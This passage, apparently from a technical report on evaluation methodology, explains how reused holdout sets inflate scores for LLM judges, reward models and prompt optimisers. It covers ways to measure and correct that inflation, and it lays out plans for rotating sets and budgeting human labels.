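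Having three criteria does not by itself put a project in the case that needs a much larger holdout set. When the number of criteria is fixed, the worst-case requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of looks, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The natural logarithm of 160 looks is about 5, but the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies it, so it does not show whether six domains, as in RewardBench 2, are already too many. The concern is greater for judges that score responses against long lists of criteria.

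A team can avoid most of this by fixing the weights before the first look and releasing only the weighted total, with a minimum step. If safety has to meet a minimum standard, a pass-or-fail test can check it without revealing the score. Developers who need to know which criterion is lowering a judge's total can read the separate scores on the development set instead.

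## Measuring how far a set has worn and correcting the reported score

A team that has looked at exact scores for months cannot undo the effect by adding a protective mechanism afterwards, but it can still measure how far off the current score is and report a more accurate one.

### Scoring the same system on fresh items

The basic test is to score the current system on both the reused set and fresh labelled items from the same source. The reused score minus the fresh score estimates the inflation. If a judge agrees with people on 74.4% of 500 reused items and 70% of 500 fresh ones, the estimated inflation is 4.4 points, which is the expected inflation for the highest-scoring of 40 equally good, independent checkpoints.

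The precision of this estimate depends on what the developer wants to know. To correct the reported score, they only need the present inflation. The judge and the reused set are now fixed, so the 74.4% adds no uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from the judge's true agreement rate, which is estimated from the fresh items with a standard error of about 2 points, so the 95% interval for the present inflation runs from 0.4 to 8.4 points.

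Showing that reuse caused the gap is harder. Even a judge that nobody had tuned on the set would score a little above or below its true rate there, because of the luck of the draw. To rule out this explanation, the developer has to count the random error in both scores, which gives

sqrt(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points

The 4.4-point gap is only 1.5 times this standard error, so two sets that nobody had reused would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time.

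The table shows how the two standard errors change with the number of fresh items, for 500 reused items and a true agreement of 70%.

| Fresh items | Standard error, present inflation | Standard error, whether reuse caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

Collecting more fresh labels makes the corrected score as precise as the labelling budget allows. It helps much less in explaining why the original score differed, because the sampling error from the original 500 items remains.

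*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points to a way round this limit. It notes that image models older than ImageNet, which nobody could have fitted to its test set, also lost a comparable amount of accuracy on the rebuilt version. A reward-training project can use its first judge, written before anyone looked at the set, as a similar control. The developer scores the first and current judges on both the reused and fresh items, then compares the current judge's gain over the first on each set. If the reused set happens to be easier, it is easier for both judges, so most of that difference cancels. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two judges' item scores, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 1.8. With a correlation below 0.5, the control makes the test less precise.

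*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes how to build a new test set for a public benchmark years later, and uses a more cautious rule to compare the scores. It first tests statistically whether the new items could have come from the same distribution as the old ones. It then adds the margins of error of the two scores to get a threshold, which is 11.5 points for two sets of 500 items at 99% confidence. It attributes any larger gap to direct or indirect exposure to the public data. That includes leakage, so a developer who finds such a gap should also search the training data for copies of the reused items.

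The best fresh items come from the same collection as the reused ones. *Cold Case* (2019) obtained such items for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had reused for decades, by reconstructing 50,000 digits from the original test set that had never been distributed. Repeated use had affected absolute scores, but far less than people had feared. The paper concludes that a shifting data distribution is much more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set.

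Testing on fresh items can reverse a choice between systems as well as lower a score. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) compared new judge designs with the strongest existing one, first on a selection split of about 130 items and then on 238 others. Of three designs that advanced to the second split, one fell from 2.2 points ahead to 14.3 points behind, and another from 5.9 points ahead to 5 points behind. The third stayed ahead, by 3.7 points and then 6.3, but neither lead was statistically significant.

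### Separating overfitting from a changed policy

If the policy has changed since the team labelled its set, fresh items from the current policy differ from the reused ones both because nobody has selected on them and because they contain a different kind of response. Either difference could cause a gap in scores between the two sets. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, proposes a formal test for overfitting and points out that it may also flag a distribution shift.

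A comparison in two steps can separate them. The developer scores the judge on three sets, shown here with invented results.

| Items | Responses written by | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 reused | Old policy | 78% |
| 500 fresh | Old policy | 74% |
| 500 fresh | Current policy | 69% |

The first two rows differ only in reuse, so reuse inflated the score by about 4 points. The last two differ only in the policy, so the new responses account for about 5 points of the drop. A team that had skipped the middle measurement would have seen a 9-point drop and might have blamed all of it on overfitting.

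The total of 9 points has a standard error of 2.1, but the split between the two causes is less certain. If the middle score is 2 points too low by chance, the estimated inflation is 2 points too large and the estimated effect of the new policy is 2 points too small. The 5-point effect has a standard error of 2.9.

The split matters because inflation requires correcting the score, whereas a drop on the current policy's responses requires revising the judge using labels from that policy.

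To get new items like those in the original set, the developer can use stored responses that nobody labelled, or run the old checkpoint on new prompts from the original source. The new set should also have the same mix of items as the old one. Kochelka and colleagues balanced their tuning sample by factuality, model and language, and used the same design for the 108 held-out texts. If the mix differs, the developer can compare scores within each category and then weight the categories equally in both sets.

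When a policy checkpoint is scored, the reused items are prompts, and the checkpoint writes new responses to all of them. Annotators can rate its responses to reused prompts and to fresh prompts from the same source in one batch. The difference in ratings estimates how far the project has fitted the policy to the reused prompts. Comparing ratings on the fresh prompts with ratings on prompts that users are sending now shows how changes in use affect the ratings.

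### New annotators and new instructions

Fresh labels come from different annotators working later, often with revised instructions. These changes can move a score by more than overfitting inflated it, as with the rebuilt ImageNet.

A team can check for this by mixing some of the old items, unmarked, into the fresh batch. The annotators should not see the original verdicts or the judge's choices. (Kochelka and colleagues hid both the judge's scores and the model names during annotation.) The team then compares the judge's agreement with the old verdicts to its agreement with the new verdicts on the same items.

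Relabelling a few items detects only large changes. Suppose the old and new verdicts differ on 20 of 100 relabelled items. If there are only two possible verdicts, the judge agrees with either the old or the new one on each of these items, so the change in its agreement has a standard error of sqrt(20)/100, or about 4.5 points. Relabelling all 500 items would reduce this to 2 points if verdicts differed at the same rate.

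A judge's agreement can fall on relabelled items because the new annotators apply different standards, or because the developer tuned the judge to fit mistakes in the original verdicts that the new annotators do not repeat. Scoring a second judge that nobody tuned on the set helps separate these causes. If the tuned judge loses 7 points on the relabelled items and the untuned one loses 2, the change of annotators probably explains about 2 points and overfitting to the old verdicts the other 5.

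### How small an audit can be

Hu and Tang measured how much a small audit set improves the accuracy of the gain reported by an automatic loop that rewrites its own instructions. They scored the starting instruction and the version in use after 19 generations on items the loop had never used for selection, then compared the difference with the gain on 300 other held-out items. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain the loop reported was 10.8 points too high on average, and its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error, was 15.5 points. An audit on 64 items removed the bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. The audit used 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates.

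The table gives the typical error of each way of estimating the gain, in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Own report after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

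An audit is unbiased, but it can still be further from the true score than the loop's report. With 256 selection items, the loop's report was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was smaller than that of an audit on 64 or 128 items. Small audits are also too noisy to measure small gains. The average true gain in the 16-item runs was 6.2 points, about the same as the error of the 64-item audit. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

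In the judge example, the score of the best of 40 independent, equally good candidates on 500 reused items has a typical error of 4.5 points, nearly all of it bias. About 100 unused items would estimate that candidate's true agreement equally well. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the inflation is smaller, and matching the reused set's accuracy takes about 280 unused items.

### Shrinking the loop's own scores

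A developer without unused labels can try to correct the scores using the loop's own records. Hu and Tang tested this with the real share h from their model, the part of a winner's lead over its batch that should persist on new items.

The loop stores which items each candidate got right. A program can use the items on which candidates differ to calculate how much the scores in a batch would vary by chance alone. It attributes any additional variance to real differences between candidates, and estimates h as the share of the total variance that those differences account for. The corrected gain for each accepted change is the batch's average measured gain plus h times the winner's lead over that average.

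Shrinkage reduced the average overstatement in the 16-item runs from 10.8 points to 0.7 without any extra scoring. For individual model-task pairs, the error in the corrected gain still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The corrected gain was too low on TREC, where the first accepted changes were large and real, and too high on Banking77 and GSM8K.

The method fails in this way because it relies on differences within a batch, which do not reveal luck in the current instruction's score. Shrinkage does not change the batch average, so this error remains in the final report. Predicting how much the score overstates an accepted change also requires a prior estimate of how much changes usually help, which Hu and Tang took from a separate pilot with a large evaluation set. Even that estimate does not reveal the inflation that builds up over many generations. Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out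 score with its standard error next to the score used for selection.

### Choosing and reporting on the same fresh pool

Sometimes a team has fresh items but still has several candidates to choose from. If it scores all of them on the fresh pool and reports the winner, the winner's curse returns. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN for this situation. It works as follows:

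1. The search finishes, and the team freezes a shortlist of candidates. Nobody may add to it or edit a candidate after this point.
2. The team scores the shortlist on a separate pool of items that the search never used.
3. A program splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half. It uses the scores on the first half to give each candidate a weight, and then takes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
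4. It repeats the split ten times and averages the results.

If S_k is candidate k's score on the scoring half, its weight is

w_k = exp(S_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(S_j / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates. The final figure is the expected score of a rule that picks one candidate at random, with these weights as the probabilities.

An item can affect the result through the held-out scores and through the choice of weights, and the confidence interval accounts for both. The program calculates each item's total contribution, then repeatedly multiplies the contributions by random numbers to measure how much the estimate would vary with a different pool. This does not require repeating the search.

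In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, the 95% intervals contained the correct value between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the top score was 4.3 points too high, and an ordinary interval around it contained the correct value only 49.3% of the time. When one of two equally good systems had 50 candidates and the other had three, comparing their best scores favoured the system with more candidates 94% of the time.

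SIREN's interval is for the random rule applied to the frozen shortlist, which may not be what the team deploys. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal because the scores lie between 0 and 1. For ten candidates scoring from 60% to 69%, the best gets a weight of 10.5% and the worst 9.6%, so the reported figure would be about 64.6%, close to the plain average, even if the team deployed the candidate at 69%. A smaller τ puts more weight on the best candidate. But if SIREN simply picks the top scorer in each split, its intervals become too narrow when candidates are nearly tied, and in one simulation they contained the right value only 89.8% of the time.

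This affects how to read the results on real models. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The table compares four ways of reporting the result. "Common target" is the score of SIREN's random rule, and "own target" is the score each method's own rule would get on fresh data.

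| Reporting method | Average absolute error, common target | Average absolute error, own target | Correct on whether tuning helped, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 points | 0.22 points | 165 of 176 |
| Top scorer from one half, scored on the other | 1.67 points | 1.28 points | 126 of 176 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 points | 0.56 points | 148 of 176 |
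| SIREN | 0.24 points | 0.24 points | 165 of 176 |

The highest score, judged against its own target, was as accurate as SIREN. The pools had more than 1,000 items and the shortlists at most ten candidates, so the final choice could add little inflation. SIREN's advantage should be larger with a few hundred labels and a longer shortlist, as in the simulations, but its intervals would also be wide, since they spanned 13 to 19 points with 100 items.

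Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole search for one model with five different development samples. The score of SIREN's rule in the original run was 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts from the repeated searches. The 95% interval ran from −2.98 to 1.89, which is too wide to show that the two scores agree to within a point.

For a reward-training team, SIREN's most important condition is that the search never used the pool. SIREN cannot correct scores on a set that developers have consulted for months, because the shortlisted candidates already depend on its items. A team that has already settled on one judge does not need SIREN, because the judge's plain score on the fresh pool is unbiased.

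### When the reused score rises and the fresh score stays flat

Suppose a judge's agreement rises from 70% to 76% on the reused set over five iterations, but on 500 fresh items the first judge scores 70% and the latest 71%. The reused set probably overstates the progress, because the two gains differ by 5 points, which is about 2.4 standard errors if the two judges' item scores have a correlation of 0.5.

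A flat score on fresh items is much weaker evidence that the judge has not improved. The 1-point gain on fresh items has a 95% interval from −3 to +5, so the real gain could be nearly as large as the gain on the reused set. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,000 fresh items.

Hu and Tang's runs from a competent starting instruction show how the precision of a held-out score affects what it can rule out. With 16 selection items, the average reported gain on Banking77 was 11.7 points, but the held-out gain was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.4 across eight runs, which leaves little room for a useful improvement. On TREC, the reported gain was 14.8 points and the held-out result was a loss of 1.5, but the standard error was 2.7, so a real gain of a few points remains possible.

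A score can also be heavily inflated when the system has made large real gains, as happened when GEPA started from a one-sentence instruction on TREC. A team that finds its holdout set is worn should therefore distrust the score but not automatically discard the system.

The fresh score can also stay flat if each iteration uses new items from the current policy, because the responses may become harder to tell apart as the policy improves. A better judge could then still score 70%. Scoring the old judge on the new items shows whether the new one is better. If the old judge gets 65% on them, the new one has improved by 5 points.

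Finally, if a developer changes the judge in response to the flat score, the 500 items are no longer fresh for the next version.

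## Rotating sets and budgeting human labels

Labels are no longer fresh once someone acts on the results, so a team with a limited budget should decide in advance which labels it will use to examine errors, which to choose between candidates, and which to measure the outcome.

### Open, selection and audit sets

Developers and prompt optimisers may read everything in the open set and use its labels to study the judge's mistakes, edit the rubric, and train a reward model. Only a scoring program reads the items in the selection set, and the audit set stays sealed until the team wants to know how good the system really is.

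*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for which one team supplies the test items and sets the reliability requirements, and another builds the models. After each new version, the developers learn only whether it passed. In a stricter mode, the tool emails the result to someone whose mailbox the developers cannot open. In a small project, the same people often do both jobs, so file permissions have to enforce the separation. In particular, an automatic prompt optimiser should have no access to the selection labels.

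The table lists the rules that follow from the earlier sections and the support for each one.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Read errors only on open items | Measured: research agents overfitted when they could read validation items but not when they saw only scores, though other conditions also differed |
| Keep an audit set that nobody uses for choosing | Proved: its score is unbiased. Measured: 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain |
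| Fix the list of candidates before scoring any of them | Proved if each list gets fresh items; a judgement if several lists share a set |
| Count rounds as well as looks | Proved: with fresh items for each round, the guarantee depends far more on rounds |
| Release only pass or fail where that is enough | Proved: it allows fewer possible histories. Measured: agents did as well with one bit as with a score |
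| Log every look | Judgement |
| Retire a set by a rule fixed beforehand | Proved for a set number of pass-or-fail answers; a judgement for exact scores |
| Move retired items into the open set or the training data | Judgement |

Fixing the list means that nobody edits a candidate once scoring starts, a condition Zhang and colleagues also set for SIREN. A team needs a log to count its rounds and apply a retirement rule, though the log alone does not protect the holdout set. Each log entry should name the candidate, the set, the result, and who or what saw the result.

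### A plan for 6,000 labels

Suppose a team can afford 6,000 labels for a project with 12 iterations.

| Use | Labels | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Open set | 1,500 | Available throughout |
| Selection | 3,000 | Six blocks of 500, each for two iterations |
| Audit | 1,500 | 500 each after iterations 4, 8 and 12 |

In each iteration, the developers read errors in the open set and write a list of candidates, say 16 judge prompts. They freeze the list, and a program scores each candidate on the current block. After two iterations, the block joins the open set and a new block replaces it. The audit items also join after use, so the open set grows from 1,500 items to 5,000 by iteration 11. The team should label each block shortly before using it, so that the responses come from a recent policy.

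A block of 500 can only detect large differences. Suppose two judges give different verdicts on 15% of the items. On each of those items, exactly one of them agrees with the human. If the judges are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

sqrt(0.15 / 500) = 1.7 points

A comparison on one block has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level only if that difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 5 points. Most refinements late in a project make a smaller difference, so one block is enough to catch a serious mistake but not to choose reliably between two versions of similar quality.

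An audit of 500 items estimates the current judge's agreement with people with a standard error of about 2 points. Scoring the project's first judge on the same items also measures progress. If the two judges disagree on 25% of the items, the estimated gain has a standard error of 2.2 points. Saving all 1,500 audit labels for the end would reduce the standard error of the final agreement rate to 1.2 points, but the team would discover a failure only after the last iteration. Whether to split the labels into three audits depends on whether the team values early detection more than a precise final estimate.

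### Retiring a set by a fixed rule

A team that decides when to retire a set after seeing its scores can keep the sets on which its system scores well and replace the others. The tool that Renggli and colleagues describe avoids this by requiring the user to state in advance how many versions will be evaluated on a test set, for example 32. It counts the uses and raises an alarm when the limit is reached. The user then supplies a new set and can give the old one to the developers as a validation set.

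The limit determines how many items the set needs. If developers see only pass or fail, 32 versions can produce 2^32 possible histories of results, and the set must be large enough for the estimates to be reliable across all of them. For a test of whether accuracy exceeds 80%, with a tolerance of 5 points and 99.99% reliability, Renggli and colleagues calculate that 6,279 items are enough. Their formula gives about 81,000 items in total if every version is tested on new ones. Reusing the set therefore takes far fewer labels when developers see only pass or fail, although a tolerance of 1 point would still require about 157,000 items.

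The tool can also retire a set as soon as one version passes. This suits projects in which most attempts fail. Until a version passes, every answer is "fail", so the developers can have responded to only one sequence of answers, and each version adds only one possible history. By the same counting, about 2,500 items would cover 32 versions.

For exact scores, measured inflation is the best guide. In their keep-if-better runs, Hu and Tang tracked how far the current instruction's score rose above its held-out accuracy, relative to the starting instruction.

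| Selection items | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

In Hu and Tang's runs, reusing 256 items for 20 generations added less than 2 points, so retiring a block of 500 after two iterations is stricter than these results require. But only a program saw the selection scores in those runs, and the model that wrote the candidates learned from other items. A team whose developers discuss every score and look at results by category leaks much more information about the set, and these runs don't show how quickly such a team would overfit to it.

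### Six blocks or one set of 3,000

The team could instead put all 3,000 selection labels into one set and reuse it for 12 iterations. The standard error of a paired comparison would fall from 1.7 points to 0.7, and the smallest difference the team could reliably detect would fall from 5 points to 2.

The gain from choosing among candidates depends on how much they really differ. Hu and Tang's selection model gives the chosen candidate's expected real lead over the average candidate on its list. The table applies the model to 16 candidates, where each pair disagrees on 15% of the items, and assumes that nobody has used the holdout set before.

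| Spread of true quality (standard deviation) | Real lead, 500 items | Real lead, 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 1 point | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points | 4.9 points | 5.2 points |

Either set is enough to pick a good candidate when the candidates differ widely, but the larger set nearly doubles the real gain from each choice when they are close.

The larger set's disadvantage is that inflation can build up with reuse. If all 16 candidates are equally good, the winner's score is inflated by 2.2 points on a fresh block of 500 and by 0.9 points on the set of 3,000. In the worst case for reuse, every new candidate inherits all of the previous winner's luck. A block then reaches 4.3 points of inflation before the team retires it, while the single set passes that level in the fifth iteration and reaches 10.6 points in the twelfth. This calculation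 is pessimistic, since inflation only doubled between the first three generations and the last ten in Hu and Tang's runs with 64 items.

If the team releases only approvals and rejections, the single set is better even when the guarantee must cover the whole project. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for medical software, where developers want to update an approved algorithm without collecting new test data each time. The possible histories of approvals and rejections form a branching tree, in which T successive tests have 2^T − 1 possible positions. A simple correction keeps the chance of even one bad approval below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among all the positions.

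The table applies that correction to 12 proposed changes, one per iteration.

| Arrangement | Possible tests | Lead needed for approval | True gain needed for an 80% chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 3,000 | 4,095 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Six blocks of 500, two tests each | 18 | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |

The single set needs a much stricter test, but its smaller standard error more than compensates. Feng and colleagues improve on the simple correction in two ways. When the program approves a change, they pass that test's share of the 5% to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes chance errors less varied. In their experiments, these methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good changes.

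Two experiments on prompt optimisation also count against changing the set too often. In Hu and Tang's one trial of a new selection set for every generation, described earlier, the final gain was smaller than with a reused set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*) tested BudgetAPO, a tool that scores every candidate on the same 10 to 30 items. When they redrew those items at every step, the average score over seven benchmarks fell by 1.4 points. Most of the loss came from one benchmark, and redrawing helped on two others. Re-scoring the current prompt on each new draw also takes computation that could be used for new candidates.

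Both experiments changed the items at every step, so they don't show what happens with a slower rotation, and neither involved reward training. Together with the calculations, they suggest that one large reused set is the better choice when a program makes the selection, the candidates are close in quality, and the reported score comes from a sealed audit set.

Rotation is better when developers or optimisers receive more information than the result of the choice, such as scores by category or individual failures. It also helps when the policy is changing quickly, because a set labelled at the start goes out of date. Each retired block also gives the developers 500 more items to learn from, whereas a single set stays closed to them for the whole project.

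### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If false improvements are the problem, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before keeping a change. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with simply keeping any rewrite that scored better:

- McNemar's test counts only the items on which the candidate and the current version differ, and accepts the candidate if it wins more of them than chance would explain.
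- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A calibrated gate uses earlier runs, in which a large held-out set had measured every rewrite's true effect, to estimate the candidate's real gain. It accepts only if the measured gain and the estimate are both positive.

None of these methods improved whole runs. With 16 selection items, the calibrated gate finished 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below it, though chance could explain both differences. McNemar's test lost most of the available gain on TREC, finishing 7.4 points lower for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger one. The calibrated gate comparison could only detect improvements of about 3 points or more, so it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

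The calibrated gate did help when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on fresh items. With 16 items, keeping any better-scoring rewrite lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, whereas the gate raised it by 0.28, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. With 128 items, the two rules performed almost equally well.

Reuse of the holdout set may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs. If lock-in already makes the simple rule strict, a stricter test adds little protection and rejects more real gains. These gains are especially valuable early in a run, when the first rewrites of a short instruction often bring large improvements.

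### Accepting changes by betting

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop at any moment without losing its guarantee, which statisticians call anytime-valid. The test works like a gambler betting that the candidate is better than the current version:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The program scores both versions on one item after another and skips items on which both are right or both are wrong.
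3. On each remaining item, the gambler bets half of the current wealth on the candidate. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong.
4. The program accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, it rejects the candidate.

If the candidate is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the program checks. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, since 1.5^8 is 25.6.

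Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts, using 40 reused items to decide which changes to keep and 120 separate items to audit those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The simple keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and the audit showed no gain for 30% to 42% of them. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. In both experiments, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items avoided false changes about as well as PACE.

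Shawn's conclusions differ from Hu and Tang's partly because the available gains differed in size. Removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by 57 points or more, a gain large enough for any test to detect. When Shawn used a milder handicap, which lowered accuracy by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

PACE has little power to detect small gains. The wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, which is a true gain of about 4 points for judges that disagree on 15% of items. A candidate that is 2 points better wins only 57% of the disagreements, so PACE would usually reject it, even with tens of thousands of items. Betting a tenth of the wealth instead of half would make that gain detectable, but would typically take about 2,400 items.

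The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. If a team tests 16 useless candidates separately on fresh items and the results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 56%. Raising the required wealth from 20 to 320 lowers that limit to 5%.

More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the items had no influence on the candidate, so that each disagreement is a coin toss if the new judge is no better than the old one. Suppose a prompt optimiser was given the selection items with their labels, and it adds three narrow instructions that each change three verdicts to match an annotator's mistakes. The new judge wins nine disagreements and loses none. Its wealth passes 20 at the eighth win, and the program accepts a judge that is no better on new items.

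Hu and Tang point out that two common practices void the guarantee: reusing items across generations and choosing the best of several candidates before the test. Shawn acknowledges that PACE has no proof for a whole run on a reused set and relies on experiments for that case. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. A self-improving system also produces the data and the evaluator used to revise it, which breaks an assumption behind most learning guarantees.

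Reuse can make PACE too strict as well as too lenient, because with lock-in, an equally good newcomer will win fewer than half of the disagreements. A team cannot tell from the reused items alone which effect is stronger. In the 6,000-label plan, the guarantee would hold for a single candidate in the first iteration on a new block, but not in the second.

### More items or more candidates

A fixed budget can pay for many rough comparisons or a few precise ones. BudgetAPO settles this before the search begins. It scores the starting prompt on 16 items and uses the spread σ of those scores to set the number of items for every later comparison:

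s = (σ / τ)²

Here τ is the standard error the user will accept, 10 points by default. The tool rounds s and keeps it between 10 and 30. A budget of 250 scored answers allows 11 rounds of two candidates with 10 items each, or four rounds with 25 items.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, adjusting the number of items to the noise raised the score by 1.8 points compared with always using 20. The default τ gave the best average score, 71.6%, while tighter and looser targets gave 69.2% to 70.3%. Some established optimisers did badly on such a small budget. GEPA, which starts by scoring a large validation set, returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO.

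This trade-off concerns computation for judges, because the program can score any number of candidates on the same stored verdicts, but it concerns labels for policy checkpoints, because people have to rate every new response. Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 ratings and choose how many checkpoints to compare. The table again uses Hu and Tang's selection model, assuming that the checkpoints' true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 points and that any two checkpoints' ratings differ on 15% of prompts.

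| Checkpoints | Prompts rated for each | Real lead of the winner over the average | Overstatement of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 250 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 8 | 125 | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 62 | 1.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 32 | 31 | 1.6 points | 9.4 points |

The real lead hardly changes between 4 and 32 checkpoints, but the overstatement grows eightfold. A wide search with few ratings per checkpoint can still find a good one, as GEPA did with small validation sets in Hu and Tang's tests, but its score is nearly useless as a measure of quality. Comparing only four to eight checkpoints loses little of the real lead and gives a more believable score. The best number depends on how much the checkpoints' true quality varies, which a team usually has to guess from earlier iterations.

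### Linking one block to the next

Rotation makes progress harder to track. If one judge scores 74% on the third block and its successor scores 76% on the fourth, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points, because one block may be easier than the other.

For judges, the program solves this without extra labels by running the outgoing judge on the new block as well. The comparison is then paired, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding up these gains over all six blocks is a poor way to measure total progress. The sum has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and each gain is biased upwards because the team chose the winner on the same items. Scoring the first and latest judges on an audit set is more precise and avoids this bias.

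The same solution is expensive for policy checkpoints because annotators would have to rate the outgoing checkpoint's responses to all 500 new prompts. Carrying some prompts over from the old block to the new one costs less, and ratings on these shared prompts show how much of a change in score comes from the prompts being easier or harder. But with 100 shared prompts, a paired comparison of two checkpoints has a standard error of 3.9 points, so this method can correct only large shifts.

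Overlapping items also let a team check for annotator drift by relabelling them, as described earlier. Drift does not affect comparisons within a block, because every candidate is scored against the same labels, but it does affect comparisons between blocks.

In the 6,000-label plan, relabelling 50 items at each of the five changeovers would take 250 labels, which could come from the open set. If old and new verdicts differ on a fifth of the items, the measured change in a judge's agreement has a standard error of 6.3 points at one changeover and 2.8 points when averaged over all five. The team would therefore detect a steady trend more easily than a shift at a single changeover.

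Items that appear in two blocks get more use than the others. The team should leave them out of the score it uses to choose between candidates, and replace them at each changeover.

### Refreshed benchmarks in practice

Public benchmarks show several ways to rotate a test set. *DeepFact* (2026) describes some that add questions current models fail, such as Dynabench, and others that follow changes in the world. FreshQA updates its questions regularly, and RealTime QA asks about recent news, for example every week. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes others, including KoLA, which renews its data in seasons, and DyCodeEval, which uses language models to write variants of existing programming problems.

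These methods are cheap where a program or a news report can supply the right answer. Human preferences have no such source, so a reward-training team has to pay people to label every new block. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Comparing two long responses takes far longer. At five minutes per comparison, each block of 500 labels would take annotators about 42 hours, and the whole 6,000-label plan would take 500 hours.

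*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of evidence about AI progress, argues that refreshed or repaired benchmarks need an explicit link to earlier versions before anyone can compare scores over time. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle evidence that conflicts with what they have learned, recommends rerunning a fixed group of questions to measure change on the same inputs, and separately running a new group to measure performance on recent material. It also recommends keeping the question identifiers, prompt templates, model settings and judge's verdicts for each release.

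*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that refreshed benchmarks are harder to maintain and standardise. It suggests combining stable anchor items, hidden refreshed items, dated releases and periodic human checks. Publishing items after use allows outside scrutiny but shortens their useful life. A private project faces the same choice when it retires a block, because items that enter a reward model's training data can no longer serve as a bridge to later blocks. The team should therefore set the overlapping items aside before releasing the rest for training.
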